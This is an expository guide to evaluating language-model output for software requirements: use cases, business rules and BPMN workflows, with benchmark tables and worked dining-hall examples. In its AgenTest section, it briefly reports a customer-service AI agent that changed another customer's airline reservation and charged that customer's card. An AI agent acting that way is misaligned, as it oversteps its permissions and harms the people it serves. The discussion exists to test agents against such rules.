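| Name | Apply for a refund |
| Actor | Student |
| Preconditions | The student has a valid login and is registered for meals |
| Main flow | 1. The student logs in and opens the refund section. 2. The student enters the reason and dates. 3. The student submits the request. 4. The system checks that the form is complete and that no request is pending for the same dates. 5. The system stores the request as "Under Review" and notifies the caretaker. 6. The system confirms receipt. |
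| Alternate flow 4a: the form is incomplete | The system marks the missing fields. The student completes them and returns to step 3. |
| Alternate flow 4b: a request is already pending for the same dates | The system shows the earlier request. The student changes the new dates and returns to step 3, or cancels the new request. |
| Postconditions after success | The request is "Under Review", and the caretaker has a notification |
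| Postconditions after cancellation | The system has stored no new request, and the earlier one is unchanged |

The same checks reveal gaps in the reference use case that Gupta and colleagues print. Its postconditions include a notification to the caretaker, but no step in the main flow sends one. One alternate flow has the postcondition "Student returns to complete the form", which is an action rather than a state. The description also covers students who can't use the dining halls for reasons other than absence, but the form asks only about an absence.

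These gaps can affect scores. If a model adds a step that notifies the caretaker, and the reference records that notification as a postcondition, a strict comparison of the main flows would count the step as a false positive. Evaluators should match the step with the postcondition instead.

It helps to have both a user and a developer check the use cases. In Anda's first year of student projects, teams acting as clients reviewed the use cases written for them and reported very few defects, but Anda and a colleague found many in the same documents. The next year's teams used a checklist covering actors, goals, steps, variations and end conditions. Anda concluded from this and a later experiment that the checklist may help people find serious defects, and that developers and end users find very different ones. In the refund use case, a student might notice that the form doesn't allow for illness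 on campus, while a developer might notice that nothing triggers the notification.

### What score to expect from a person

Even an experienced engineer wouldn't score 1.00 against the reference, though evaluators often treat that score as the standard for a model. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of work on generated diagrams, describes comparison with an expert's reference as common. Few such comparisons show how another expert would score.

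*Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (Eisenreich, Friedlaender and Wagner, 2025) reports a study in which five professional software engineers, with seven years of experience on average, each turned one short requirements text into actors and use cases by hand. They then did the same for another text with a tool based on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. The tool proposed actors, then use cases for those actors, then a diagram, and the engineers could correct the results at each stage.

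The table shows how their use cases compared with a reference, and how long the work took.

| Engineer | By hand: precision / recall / F1 | With the tool: precision / recall / F1 | Minutes by hand | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 14.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.88 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 1.00 / 0.86 | 19.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 1.00 / 0.80 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
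| 4 | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 0.75 / 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 1.00 / 0.92 | 26.3 | 10.4 |
| Average | 0.83 / 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.96 / 0.86 | 17.5 | 7.1 |

The engineers, working by hand, had an average F1 of 0.79, with individual scores from 0.67 to 0.91. A model that scored 0.80 on the same texts would be about as close to the reference as a typical engineer. Some of the engineers' shortfall is probably due to real omissions, and some comes from different views of what counts as a separate use case.

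The human score of 0.79 depends on the input. These engineers were given the requirements, while a model working from a problem statement has to infer some of them. A person would presumably miss more in that situation too, so the best baseline comes from an analyst who works from the same problem statement as the models and has seen neither the system nor the reference.

With the tool, average recall rose by 20 points and precision fell by four. Four of the five engineers found every use case in the reference, but two had a lower F1 than they had by hand. Average F1 was higher with the tool on both texts (0.84 against 0.77 on one and 0.89 against 0.80 on the other), so a difference in difficulty between the texts doesn't explain the gain.

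The study is too small to support many firm conclusions. Judging by the recall figures, the references probably contained about six and nine use cases, so each missed use case lowered recall by 11 to 17 percentage points. Every engineer worked by hand first, so practice may explain some of the 60% reduction in time, though Eisenreich and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it. They also acknowledge their reference may not be good enough for a meaningful score.

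The 0.86 reflects the combined work of Llama and the engineers, who deleted unnecessary actors and edited names during the process. The researchers had abandoned a fully automatic version because it often invented content and produced invalid diagrams.

The quality scores leave out the use case descriptions and the relationships between actors and use cases, so they don't show whether the steps worked or the failure paths were present. Participants said the generated descriptions often needed more detail. Every engineer identified all the actors with both methods, so the actor results don't show a difference between the methods.

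### Good ratings and practical use

Shi and colleagues used Qwen3-Max-Instruct to rewrite existing requirements as use cases. Two graduate students rated the text of a sample of 60, and their average scores for accuracy and completeness were between 4.4 and 4.5 out of 5. The researchers then tested whether the full set helped trace requirements to the code that implements them.

Using the generated use cases instead of the original requirements raised one tracing method's F1 from 0.25 to 0.33 for a healthcare system but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.36 for a tourism system. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to vocabulary, because the tourism requirements already used many of the same words as the code and the model had replaced some technical terms with generic ones. A fluent use case can thus be harder to trace to code than the original requirements, so evaluators should check that it keeps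 the customer's terms.

### Recovering use cases from code

Models can also write use cases for existing software. UCRBench, a benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, tests this on nine Java projects. Its reference contains 232 user-goal use cases, such as a complete task for a library member, and 324 subfunctions that support them. In December 2025, the researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode.

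The models received the code folder by folder and wrote subfunctions, then merged those with the same actor into user-goal use cases. Each use case consisted of only an actor, a name and a path (the folders containing the relevant code), so the benchmark doesn't test main flows, failure paths or postconditions.

It uses four measures, in which a prime (′) marks the model's version:

- Actor accuracy = 0.3 × Sim_s(a′, a) + 0.7 × Sim_c(a′, a). Sim_s compares the meanings of the two actors' names, and Sim_c compares their categories (end user, privileged user or system staff).
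- Name accuracy = 0.5 × Sim(v′, v) + 0.5 × Sim(n′, n), where *v* is the verb phrase and *n* the noun phrase.
- Path accuracy = |p′ ∩ p| / |p′ ∪ p|, the folders that both versions list divided by all the folders that either lists.
- Omission rate = unmatched reference use cases / all reference use cases.

The actor formula can give a high score to the wrong actor. Suppose a model names the warden instead of the caretaker, both count as system staff, and their names have a similarity of 0.5. The score is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85, although the software would give the decision to the wrong person. For path accuracy, if the reference has only the refund and billing folders and a model lists those two plus the menu folder, the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

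These are the averages over the nine projects, with accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Level and measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subfunction: actor | 77.2 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 62.2 |
| Subfunction: name | 36.4 | 35.0 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| Subfunction: path | 59.2 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| Subfunction: omission rate | 43% | 26% | 35% | 33% |
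| User goal: actor | 73.4 | 74.1 | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| User goal: name | 36.2 | 35.5 | 42.0 | 43.4 |
| User goal: path | 49.7 | 50.7 | 67.0 | 63.8 |
| User goal: omission rate | 65% | 63% | 44% | 53% |

The omission rate rose for every model when it merged subfunctions into user goals, so choosing the right goal level was a large part of the difficulty. The models also tended to use general actors such as "user" or "developer" and often missed more specific ones, such as students and teachers in the library system.

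The averages hide very large differences between projects. Each cell below gives the omission rate for subfunctions, followed by the rate for user goals.

| Project | Lines of code | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 863 | 27% / 50% | 33% / 42% | 20% / 33% | 20% / 33% |
| Chatkit | 4,696 | 50% / 65% | 20% / 80% | 45% / 85% | 50% / 75% |
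| Baseadmin | 5,488 | 69% / 65% | 48% / 38% | 52% / 54% | 55% / 54% |
| Poli | 6,200 | 68% / 67% | 36% / 40% | 59% / 20% | 59% / 33% |
| Petclinic | 9,894 | 45% / 61% | 40% / 71% | 47% / 74% | 47% / 63% |
| Didicar | 10,025 | 30% / 72% | 10% / 68% | 23% / 28% | 23% / 36% |
| Ruoyi | 12,091 | 55% / 73% | 34% / 68% | 32% / 59% | 19% / 9% |
| JetUML | 32,452 | 36% / 80% | 11% / 82% | 26% / 16% | 19% / 84% |
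| Xpipe | 66,609 | 5% / 52% | 5% / 79% | 8% / 31% | 8% / 90% |

With reasoning, the share of user goals that DeepSeek omitted rose from 16% to 84% in JetUML and fell from 59% to 9% in Ruoyi. Xiao and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Xpipe, the largest project, had the lowest omission rates for subfunctions, but this isn't evidence that large projects are easy. UCRBench doesn't report precision, and GPT-5's padded list of more than 2,000 subfunctions would have a precision below 0.02 if each subfunction could match only one reference item.

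The low name scores also suggest that some pairs may describe different functions, because the benchmark's program accepts the most similar name available, even if it isn't very similar. If so, the true omission rates are even higher. Someone would have to read a sample of the pairs to find out.

Recovering use cases from code differs from writing them from a problem statement. The functions are already in the code, so the model mainly has to decide which ones matter to a user and how to group them. A problem statement may mention only some of the functions, so the model has to infer the rest without inventing any. Code can also contain exact limits that a problem statement omits, such as a maximum absence of 15 days, but it may not show the reasons for them. If the programmers forgot a failure path, an accurate description of the code will also omit it.

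Scores from the two tasks therefore aren't comparable. GPT-4o omitted 32% of the use cases in the Mess Management System study, and GPT-5 omitted an average of 65% of the user goals in UCRBench, but this doesn't mean the newer model is worse at writing use cases.

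## Checking generated business rules

All four models in the Mess Management System study had their lowest item-level recall on business rules. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.50, compared with at least 0.68 for use cases and 0.75 for workflows. Recall may have been low because the problem statement left out the local policies behind the rules, because the models wrote plausible rules that differed from the reference, or because the raters matched the rules too strictly.

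### Why the models found so few rules

The one reference rule that Gupta and colleagues print, on refunds, refers only to a valid reason and a duration within policy limits. It doesn't give the longest absence that qualifies, which no model could guess. A model could have written a similar rule knowing little more than that the caretaker decides on refunds. If the other nine rules are equally general, missing numbers can't explain much of the low recall, although the problem statement may have omitted whole subjects.

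GPT-4o's results fit the second explanation better. The paper describes it as writing from what the problem statement explicitly contained, yet seven of its ten rules matched none of the reference rules. If that description is right, those seven had some basis in the problem statement, and the human writers either left them out or put them elsewhere. The reference does contain rules outside its list of ten, such as an alternate flow in the refund use case that stops a student from having two pending requests for the same period. A model could reasonably write this as a business rule, but raters who looked only at the ten reference rules would count it as unmatched.

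The effect of strict matching is hard to judge because the paper doesn't explain how the raters decided that two rules matched. The raters considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 23 unmatched rules irrelevant or repetitive, so more lenient matching might not have added many matches.

Evaluators with the original files could test all three explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
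|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Add the institute's policies to the problem statement and run the models again | Recall rises mainly on rules that two people had labeled "unavailable" |
| Different choice of rules | Look for each unmatched rule in the reference's use cases and workflows, then run the models again with a list of the ten decisions that need rules | Many unmatched rules turn up elsewhere in the reference, or recall rises once the models know which decisions to cover |
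| Strict matching | Have two people match the existing outputs again, accepting partial matches | Recall rises without any new output |

In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) found that specifying a decision's inputs and possible outcomes helped models more than adding detailed annotations to the legal text. Without that specification, the models added inputs of their own.

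Evaluators can also let the model ask for missing information and record what it learns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models this way in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, using a real project to turn plain-language questions into database queries. They withheld 14 to 17 of the customer's 17 requirements, and each model had to question a simulated customer before writing its requirements document. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recovered 82% of the withheld requirements.

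The published totals for all the runs show where the rest were lost:

| Did the customer disclose the requirement? | Did the document include it correctly? | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,248 | 46% |
| Yes | No | 874 | 12% |
| No | Yes | 979 | 14% |
| No | No | 1,949 | 28% |

About 69% of the failures involved information the model never obtained, and 31% involved information the customer had given it. These shares are approximate because people agreed with the model judge on only 71% of its decisions about what the document included. The requirements also covered things such as accuracy targets and hardware, rather than IF-THEN rules. Still, counting only the final requirements would have shown a 40% failure rate without separating the two causes.

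### Extracting, inferring and inventing rules

The labels for reference rules correspond to three things a model can do. It can extract a rule that the source states (stated), infer one that only the context supports (inferable), or invent one that nothing in the source supports (unavailable).

A single generated rule can mix stated, inferred and invented content. For example, "A student may cancel their own refund request up to two days before leaving" could combine a stated right to cancel, an inferred restriction to the student's own requests and an invented deadline.

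A suggestion to automate a tedious manual task could count as a mistake when a model is tested on extracting stated requirements, but as a success when it is tested on inferring unstated ones. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company. At the best of four temperature settings, the model extracted stated requirements with 73% precision and 100% recall. About two-thirds of the false positives came from remarks about manual work that nobody had asked to automate. When asked to infer unstated needs, the model produced 104, and two experts thought that on average 75% of them would save time.

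Evaluators should tell the model whether to extract stated rules or infer unstated ones, and score the two tasks separately. Precision and recall suit extraction, because people can mark every stated rule in advance. For inference, evaluators should measure the share of rules that the system's owner confirms. They should list invented details as questions for the owner.

### Extracting rules the text states

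Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Business as Rulesual*, tested rule extraction with a benchmark called BREX. They published the paper in May 2025 and later revised it to include newer models such as GPT-5. BREX contains 409 business documents from more than 30 fields. Most of the documents are real, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the text, which experts then revised. Experts annotated 2,855 rules in the documents, marking only explicit ones.

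Each rule pairs a condition with an action. The condition has a kind of input, an operator such as "contains" or "greater than", and a value. For a dining hall, it might be "length of absence, greater than, 15 days", with the action "the student uploads a document". The annotators also linked rules in three ways:

- Sequential (2,330 links): one rule comes before another. A bank customer chooses a currency and then chooses between cash and remittance.
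- Conditional (722 links): the answer to one rule determines which rule applies next. A car-rental customer who chooses a sedan then selects a rental period, while one who chooses an RV states the purpose of the trip.
- Parallel (417 links): several rules apply at once. A student signing up for a course chooses both its format and its length.

The table gives F1 scores for seven of the 13 models. The first two columns are averages over five prompts.

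| Model | Inputs, values and actions | Operators | Links between rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.905 | 0.874 | 0.764 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (experimental) | 0.902 | 0.861 | 0.601 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.482 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5 | 0.862 | 0.839 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.837 | 0.731 | 0.485 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.550 |

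Across the 13 models, scores for the content of single rules ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and scores for links ranged from 0.43 to 0.76. Kimi almost equaled Gemini on single rules but was far behind on links. A specification can contain every rule and still produce the wrong result if it applies them in the wrong order. In the Jabalpur reference, for example, the result depends on whether the system shortens an overlong refund before or after the caretaker's review.

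These scores suggest that models can usually restate a rule that appears in their input, so difficulty with the IF-THEN format probably didn't cause the low recall in the Mess Management System study. The comparison is loose, though, because most of the models in BREX are newer than those in that study.

The scores also make extraction look somewhat easier than it is, because they measure the parts of a rule, and a rule is useful only if all its parts are right. If a model gets each of three parts right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. BREX also doesn't cover exceptions, although they have their own field in the template used by Gupta and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have had a slight advantage on text it had written.

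One document in BREX shows how strict matching can lower a score. Employees choose personal, sick or annual leave and then enter its length. The reference has four rules, one listing the leave types and one for each type. Some models merged the last three into one rule, which loses no information because the action is the same for each type. If evaluators required exact matches, only one of the two resulting rules would match, giving a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.25.

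Models extracted rules only slightly better on average when they first wrote them as pseudo-code, an informal version of program code, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the improvement is significant. Compared with the basic prompt, the average score rose from 0.879 to 0.882 for the content of rules and from 0.840 to 0.850 for operators. Using a reasoning version of a model instead of an ordinary one made more difference. In the three direct comparisons, the reasoning version scored two to six points higher on links but slightly lower on the content of single rules.

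Gupta and colleagues suggested training models further on requirements documents. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 30B on 300 of the BREX documents, which raised its operator score from 63.6 to 72.4 out of 100 but lowered its link score from 40.8 to 24.2. The link score fell mainly because the trained model often stopped before it had classified every pair of rules.

### Inferring rules nobody wrote down

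*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, an older model, to collect rules for testing AI agents that serve airline, retail and telecom customers in a benchmark. The rules came from each agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), the definitions of its tools (the operations it can perform, such as canceling a booking), and GPT-4.1's general knowledge of the field.

One rule the researchers wanted to recover was that an airline may change a reservation only if its owner asks. This rule was not in the prompt or the tool definitions. In their example, an agent added a bag to another customer's reservation and charged that customer's card for it.

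After removing duplicates and irrelevant candidates, Quan and colleagues had 369 rules, which they split into 551 narrower ones that each covered one situation. Two of them judged whether each was correct, and a third person settled disagreements. The number of wrong rules from each source follows from the published percentages:

| Source | Rules | Correct | Wrong rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | 68 | 100% | 0 |
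| System prompt | 261 | 91.2% | 23 |
| General knowledge | 222 | 80.6% | 43 |
| All | 551 | 88.0% | 66 |

The 66 wrong rules contained three kinds of error:

- 30 had no support in their source, such as a ban on post-office-box addresses.
- 19 contradicted the prompt or a tool definition. One banned duplicate items in an exchange, although the tool explicitly allowed them.
- 17 dropped a condition. One let the agent compensate a gold member for a delayed or canceled flight even if the customer hadn't complained.

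Dropped conditions are easy to overlook because the rest of the rule comes from the source. An evaluator who checks only that the source mentions compensation for gold members would accept the last example.

The 88.0% measures precision. Nobody had a complete list of the rules these agents should follow, so recall can't be calculated, and the study's percentages aren't comparable with the recall figures from the Mess Management System study. The 80.6% for general knowledge was calculated after the researchers removed inferred rules that depended on something the system didn't record, such as whether a passenger was eligible to travel. Analysts writing requirements for new software often have no database to check rules against, so they should expect more errors. The businesses in the benchmark were fictional, so the annotators had no owner who could confirm an unwritten rule.

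Inferred rules are still worth collecting. In the tests, agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 different rules, 45 of which appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions. Agents using Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121, of which 44 appeared in neither. Many of the inferred rules concerned matters common to most businesses, such as who owns a record or which check must come first.

### What favorable ratings can miss

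Evaluators without a reference often ask people to rate the generated rules instead. *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) did this with rules from food-safety law. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each converted 30 legal provisions into Gherkin, a format that describes a situation (Given), an event (When) and the required result (Then). Ten students each rated 12 of the 60 specifications, giving 120 ratings for each criterion.

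| Criterion | Ratings in the top two of five categories |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 100% |
| Relevance | 95% |
| Completeness | 94% |
| One purpose per scenario | 93% |
| Time saved | 92% |

The 94% for completeness includes specifications that the students considered only "mostly complete". In 30 of the 120 ratings, a student thought something was missing. Eight written comments were about whole requirements that the model had left out, 13 were about missing clauses and four were about missing variants, such as a type of meat. Another 16 comments were about content that was off-topic or had no basis in the law.

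Some of the omissions were serious. One provision specifies when a label must show "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, before the name of the responsible business. The generated specification required the name but left out those words, which were the main point of the provision.

Raters can also miss an omission. The paper's introductory example is a provision on processed egg products, which divides into five requirements: an existing legal standard, a minimum share of egg solids, a maximum share of water, and limits on two bacteria counts. Neither model wrote a scenario that checks the legal standard. Claude mentioned it only in the introduction to its specification, and Llama left it out. By this count, each specification tests four of the five requirements, for a recall of 0.80. Hassani and colleagues use the example to compare how the models divided up their scenarios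 and don't mention the omission.

A favorable rating is therefore weak evidence that no rules are missing. A rater has to think of a missing rule before lowering the score for it, and two raters can overlook the same one. A rating also doesn't show how many rules there should have been. The students had the law to refer to, but someone rating dining-hall rules may have only the problem statement and not know the institute's other policies.

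Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because software can pass its tests and still break a law that the specification left out. Reviewers are more likely to notice invented content than omissions, partly because they expect it from language models. Evaluators can measure omissions by counting how many of a provision's separate requirements the model covered, as in the egg example.

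### Checking a rule step by step

Suppose a problem statement contains the sentence "Students can request special food, and the caretaker approves or rejects each request." An invented model writes three rules:

1. IF a student requests special food at least three days before the meal, THEN the caretaker approves the request.
2. IF a student has an unpaid bill, THEN the caretaker rejects the request.
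3. IF a student is ill and supplies a doctor's note, THEN the caretaker approves the request.

The evaluator starts by looking for a source for every part of each rule. The problem statement gives the caretaker the power to approve and reject, but it doesn't mention the three-day notice, the effect of an unpaid bill or the doctor's note, so the evaluator raises those as questions for the institute. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which a program records conflicting or incomplete requirements as issues instead of turning them into misleading rules.

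Copying out the source words that support each part of a rule helps expose dropped conditions. The evaluator should then read every passage of the source that no rule cites. Quan and colleagues had a model do this for the agents' prompts to find rules that the first pass had missed.

If the institute confirms all three policies, the next step is to test values at and just beyond each limit. Under rule 1, a request with exactly three days' notice should qualify, and one with two days' notice should not. Testing only one day and ten days wouldn't reveal that a model had written "more than three days" instead of "at least three days".

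The evaluator then looks for cases without an outcome and compares rules that apply to the same request. A small table does both:

| Unpaid bill? | Days of notice | Ill, with a note? | Outcome under the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | No | Approve (rule 1) |
| No | 2 | No | None, because no rule applies |
| No | 2 | Yes | Approve (rule 3) |
| Yes | 3 | No | Conflict between rules 1 and 2 |
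| Yes | 2 | Yes | Conflict between rules 2 and 3 |

The second row shows that an ELSE is missing. Adding "ELSE the caretaker rejects the request" to rule 1 would cover that case but create a conflict in the third row, where rule 3 requires approval. Combining the rules is safer: IF the student has no unpaid bill AND (gives at least three days' notice OR is ill and supplies a doctor's note), THEN the caretaker approves the request, ELSE the caretaker rejects it.

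This version assumes that an unpaid bill always blocks a request. The institute may want an exception for students who are ill, so the evaluator should ask about the last row before accepting the rule. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that handles such gaps by attaching a specific question to each one and sending it to the person who can answer.

To test an ELSE, the evaluator has to make the whole condition false. In one of the rules that Quan and colleagues collected, an airline customer may cancel a booking made within the last 24 hours, a flight the airline has canceled, a business-class booking, or a booking with insurance that covers the reason. All four conditions must be false, so a two-day-old booking isn't enough, because the customer could still cancel it if it were business class. The insurance condition is false if the customer has either no insurance or a policy that doesn't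 cover the reason.

After changing a rule, evaluators should rerun every case, including those that already passed. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports an example based on the EU regulation on compensation for air passengers, in which one change to a model's draft corrected all six failing cases without breaking any others.

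## Checking generated workflows

A workflow can take a different path each time it runs, which makes it harder to check than a list of steps. A generated workflow can contain every activity in the reference and still send a request to the wrong person or leave it stuck. Evaluators can follow a few invented requests from start to finish and check five things:

- Hand-offs: the next actor has to find out that there is work to do. If the system stores a refund request but doesn't notify the caretaker, nothing more happens.
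- Decisions: every outcome needs a path, including rejection.
- Parallel branches: if two activities can happen at the same time, the workflow should make clear whether later steps wait for both.
- Waiting: the caretaker may not respond for a week, so the workflow needs a reminder, a deadline or a substitute.
- Exceptions: if a student cancels a request while the caretaker is reviewing it, the caretaker needs to know, and the workflow has to end or resume at a definite point.

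### BPMN

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is the standard way to draw workflows. Its main symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Circle | An event, such as the start, the end, a message arriving or a deadline passing |
| Rectangle | An activity |
| Diamond with an X | An exclusive gateway, where the process follows exactly one path |
| Diamond with a + | A parallel gateway, where the process follows every path |
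| Diamond with an O | An inclusive gateway, where the process follows one or more paths |
| Solid arrow | The order of steps |
| Pool, divided into lanes | An organization and its units or roles |
| Dashed arrow | A message between pools |

Gateways also join paths, and the join has to match the split. If an exclusive gateway sends a request down one of two paths, and a parallel gateway later waits for both, the process never finishes.

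These connections can be hard for models to recover from prose. In "If the request is valid, the system stores it and notifies the caretaker. Otherwise, the student corrects the form," the correction follows directly from the validity check, although two other activities come between them. Rancea, Anghel and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Layered AI Pipeline for BPMN Generation from Natural Language*, had a language model classify 302 such connections. It got about 76% right from instructions alone and 90.7% when the prompt also contained selected examples. Their system compares each element only with the next three in the text, so it could miss an exception described a paragraph later.

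Parallel work is also rare in the available data. The PET dataset, which Rancea and colleagues used for training, has 1,679 labeled elements from 45 process descriptions. Only eight are parallel gateways, compared with 117 exclusive ones. A model could miss every parallel gateway in such a dataset with little effect on its overall score.

### Three comparisons with a reference

Two diagrams can look different but allow the same behavior. Suppose the caretaker reviews a refund request, the system adjusts the bill if the request is approved, and the student is told the outcome either way. One diagram rejoins the two paths before a single "notify the student" activity, while another has a separate one at the end of each path. Both permit the same sequences, but if each label can match only one other, the first diagram's three labels match only three of the second's four, giving a label score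 of 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 0.86.

The opposite problem is more serious, because diagrams with identical labels can behave differently. Here is a reference with four activities:

- A: the caretaker approves the refund.
- B: the system adjusts the bill.
- C: the system informs the warden.
- D: the system closes the request.

In the reference workflow, steps B and C run in parallel, and D waits for both. The diagram has eight symbols, including the start, the end and two gateways, and eight arrows. A model instead puts A, B, C and D in sequence, which takes six symbols and five arrows.

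Matching labels gives 2 × 4 / (4 + 4), or 1.00, because all four activities are present.

Comparing graph structure means counting the symbols and arrows that someone would have to add or delete to turn one diagram into the other. A common score is:

1 − edits / (all symbols and arrows in both diagrams)

If any symbol can match any other, five deletions are enough, and the score is 1 − 5/27, or 0.81. If matched activities must have the same name and matched gateways the same type, we must delete two gateways and six arrows and add three arrows. That makes 11 edits, and the score is 1 − 11/27, or 0.59.

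Comparing permitted sequences means listing the step orders each workflow allows. The reference allows A-B-C-D and A-C-B-D, but the model's version allows only the first. They share one of the two sequences, so the score is 0.50.

The last column below shows what happens if a second model reproduces the reference diagram but uses exclusive gateways instead of parallel ones. The system would then adjust the bill or inform the warden, but never both.

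| Comparison | B and C in a row | Exclusive gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Graph structure, any symbol can match any other | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Graph structure, names and types must match | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Permitted sequences | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The second model's workflow never does what the reference requires, yet it gets full marks on two of the four scores. Evaluators who use a graph score should therefore state what the score counts as a match.

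Precision and recall are also more informative here than a single overlap score. The sequential version has a precision of 1.00 because it does nothing that the reference forbids, and a recall of 0.50 because it rules out one permitted order. If the reference were sequential and the model made B and C parallel, the overlap would still be 0.50, but precision would be 0.50 and recall 1.00. Wrongly making steps parallel is usually the worse mistake. For example, if C were "send the student the new bill", the system could send the bill before adjusting it.

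Evaluators can't list every possible sequence when a workflow contains a loop, because a student could correct a form any number of times. They can instead compare which activities lead directly to which others. In the example, the reference has the links A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D, while the sequential version has A–B, B–C and C–D. The workflows share two of the five distinct links, so the score is 0.40. Evaluators can also simulate many runs of the reference and check how many the generated workflow allows.

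### Open models and human experts

Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, combined 39 measures into a framework called BEF4LLM. It has four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Validity (one measure): whether software can open the file as BPMN.
- Syntactic quality (16): whether the diagram follows BPMN's rules, for example by having a join for every split.
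- Pragmatic quality (15): how easy the diagram should be to understand, judging mainly by its size and complexity.
- Semantic quality (seven): how closely it resembles a reference diagram in labels (three measures), graph structure (two) and behavior (two).

The total score is the average of the four dimensions, so the two behavioral measures make up only about 7% of it. Leaving things out also tends to raise the pragmatic quality score, since a diagram that omits exceptions is smaller.

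In January 2026, Lauer and colleagues published results for 17 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Falcon3 families, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model turned 105 process descriptions into BPMN files, five times each, with one chance to repair an invalid file. Six models produced so few valid files that the researchers dropped them from the analysis. Among the other 11, the share of valid files ranged from 31% for Falcon3 10B to 97% for Llama 3.3 70B.

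The 11 models averaged between 0.81 and 0.91 for syntactic quality, but only between 0.53 and 0.58 for semantic quality. These averages cover only valid files, which creates the same selection effect as scoring only matched requirements. Falcon3's semantic score of 0.55 is close to Llama 3.3's 0.57, but if invalid files count as zero, the scores are about 0.17 and 0.56.

Larger models were not always better:

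| Family | Model size (billions of parameters) | Valid files | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 | 71% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 97% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 64% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 79% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 51% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 65% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 30 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 58% | 0.56 |

The two families with clear gains in validity don't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller Llama is version 3.1 and the larger one 3.3, and the two DeepSeek models are built on different base models. The researchers also counted any run longer than six minutes as invalid, so some failures were technical. The significance tests don't establish the effect of size either, because their reported results conflict. For syntactic quality, Qwen2.5 14B is better than the 32B version in one table and worse in another.

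Five process-modeling consultants and the 11 models produced diagrams for the same nine German descriptions. The consultants had the highest semantic score, but it was only 0.52, against 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B. As with the engineers who wrote use cases by hand, a score far below 1.00 can be normal for a competent person. Llama scored higher than the consultants on pragmatic quality (0.88 to 0.74) and about the same on syntactic quality (0.89 to 0.88). The paper's text ranks the consultants first once validity is included, but its table has Llama ahead, at 0.82 to 0.78.

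On this evidence, the best open models of early 2025 came close to experts on the BEF4LLM measures. The evidence that their workflows would run correctly is weak, because it covers only nine descriptions and gives so little weight to behavior. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a second study with the same pattern of good structure and weaker meaning.

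### Rebuilding diagrams from their descriptions

*Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions* (Matei, Zhenirovskyy and colleagues, April 2026) used a larger set of diagrams. It started with 750 public BPMN diagrams. GPT-4o translated them into English and repaired errors until a workflow engine, SpiffWorkflow, accepted them, which left 387 reference diagrams. GPT-4o then wrote a description of each one, and three models tried to rebuild the diagrams from the descriptions.

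The models worked in six stages. They extracted the activities and participants, analyzed the decisions, identified the data, organized it into a data model, linked it to the activities, and wrote the BPMN file. If the engine rejected a file, the model tried to repair it.

| Model | Diagrams the engine accepted | Average similarity | Average similarity, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 353 of 387 | 0.765 | 0.698 |
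| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 370 of 387 | 0.769 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 387 of 387 | 0.777 | 0.777 |

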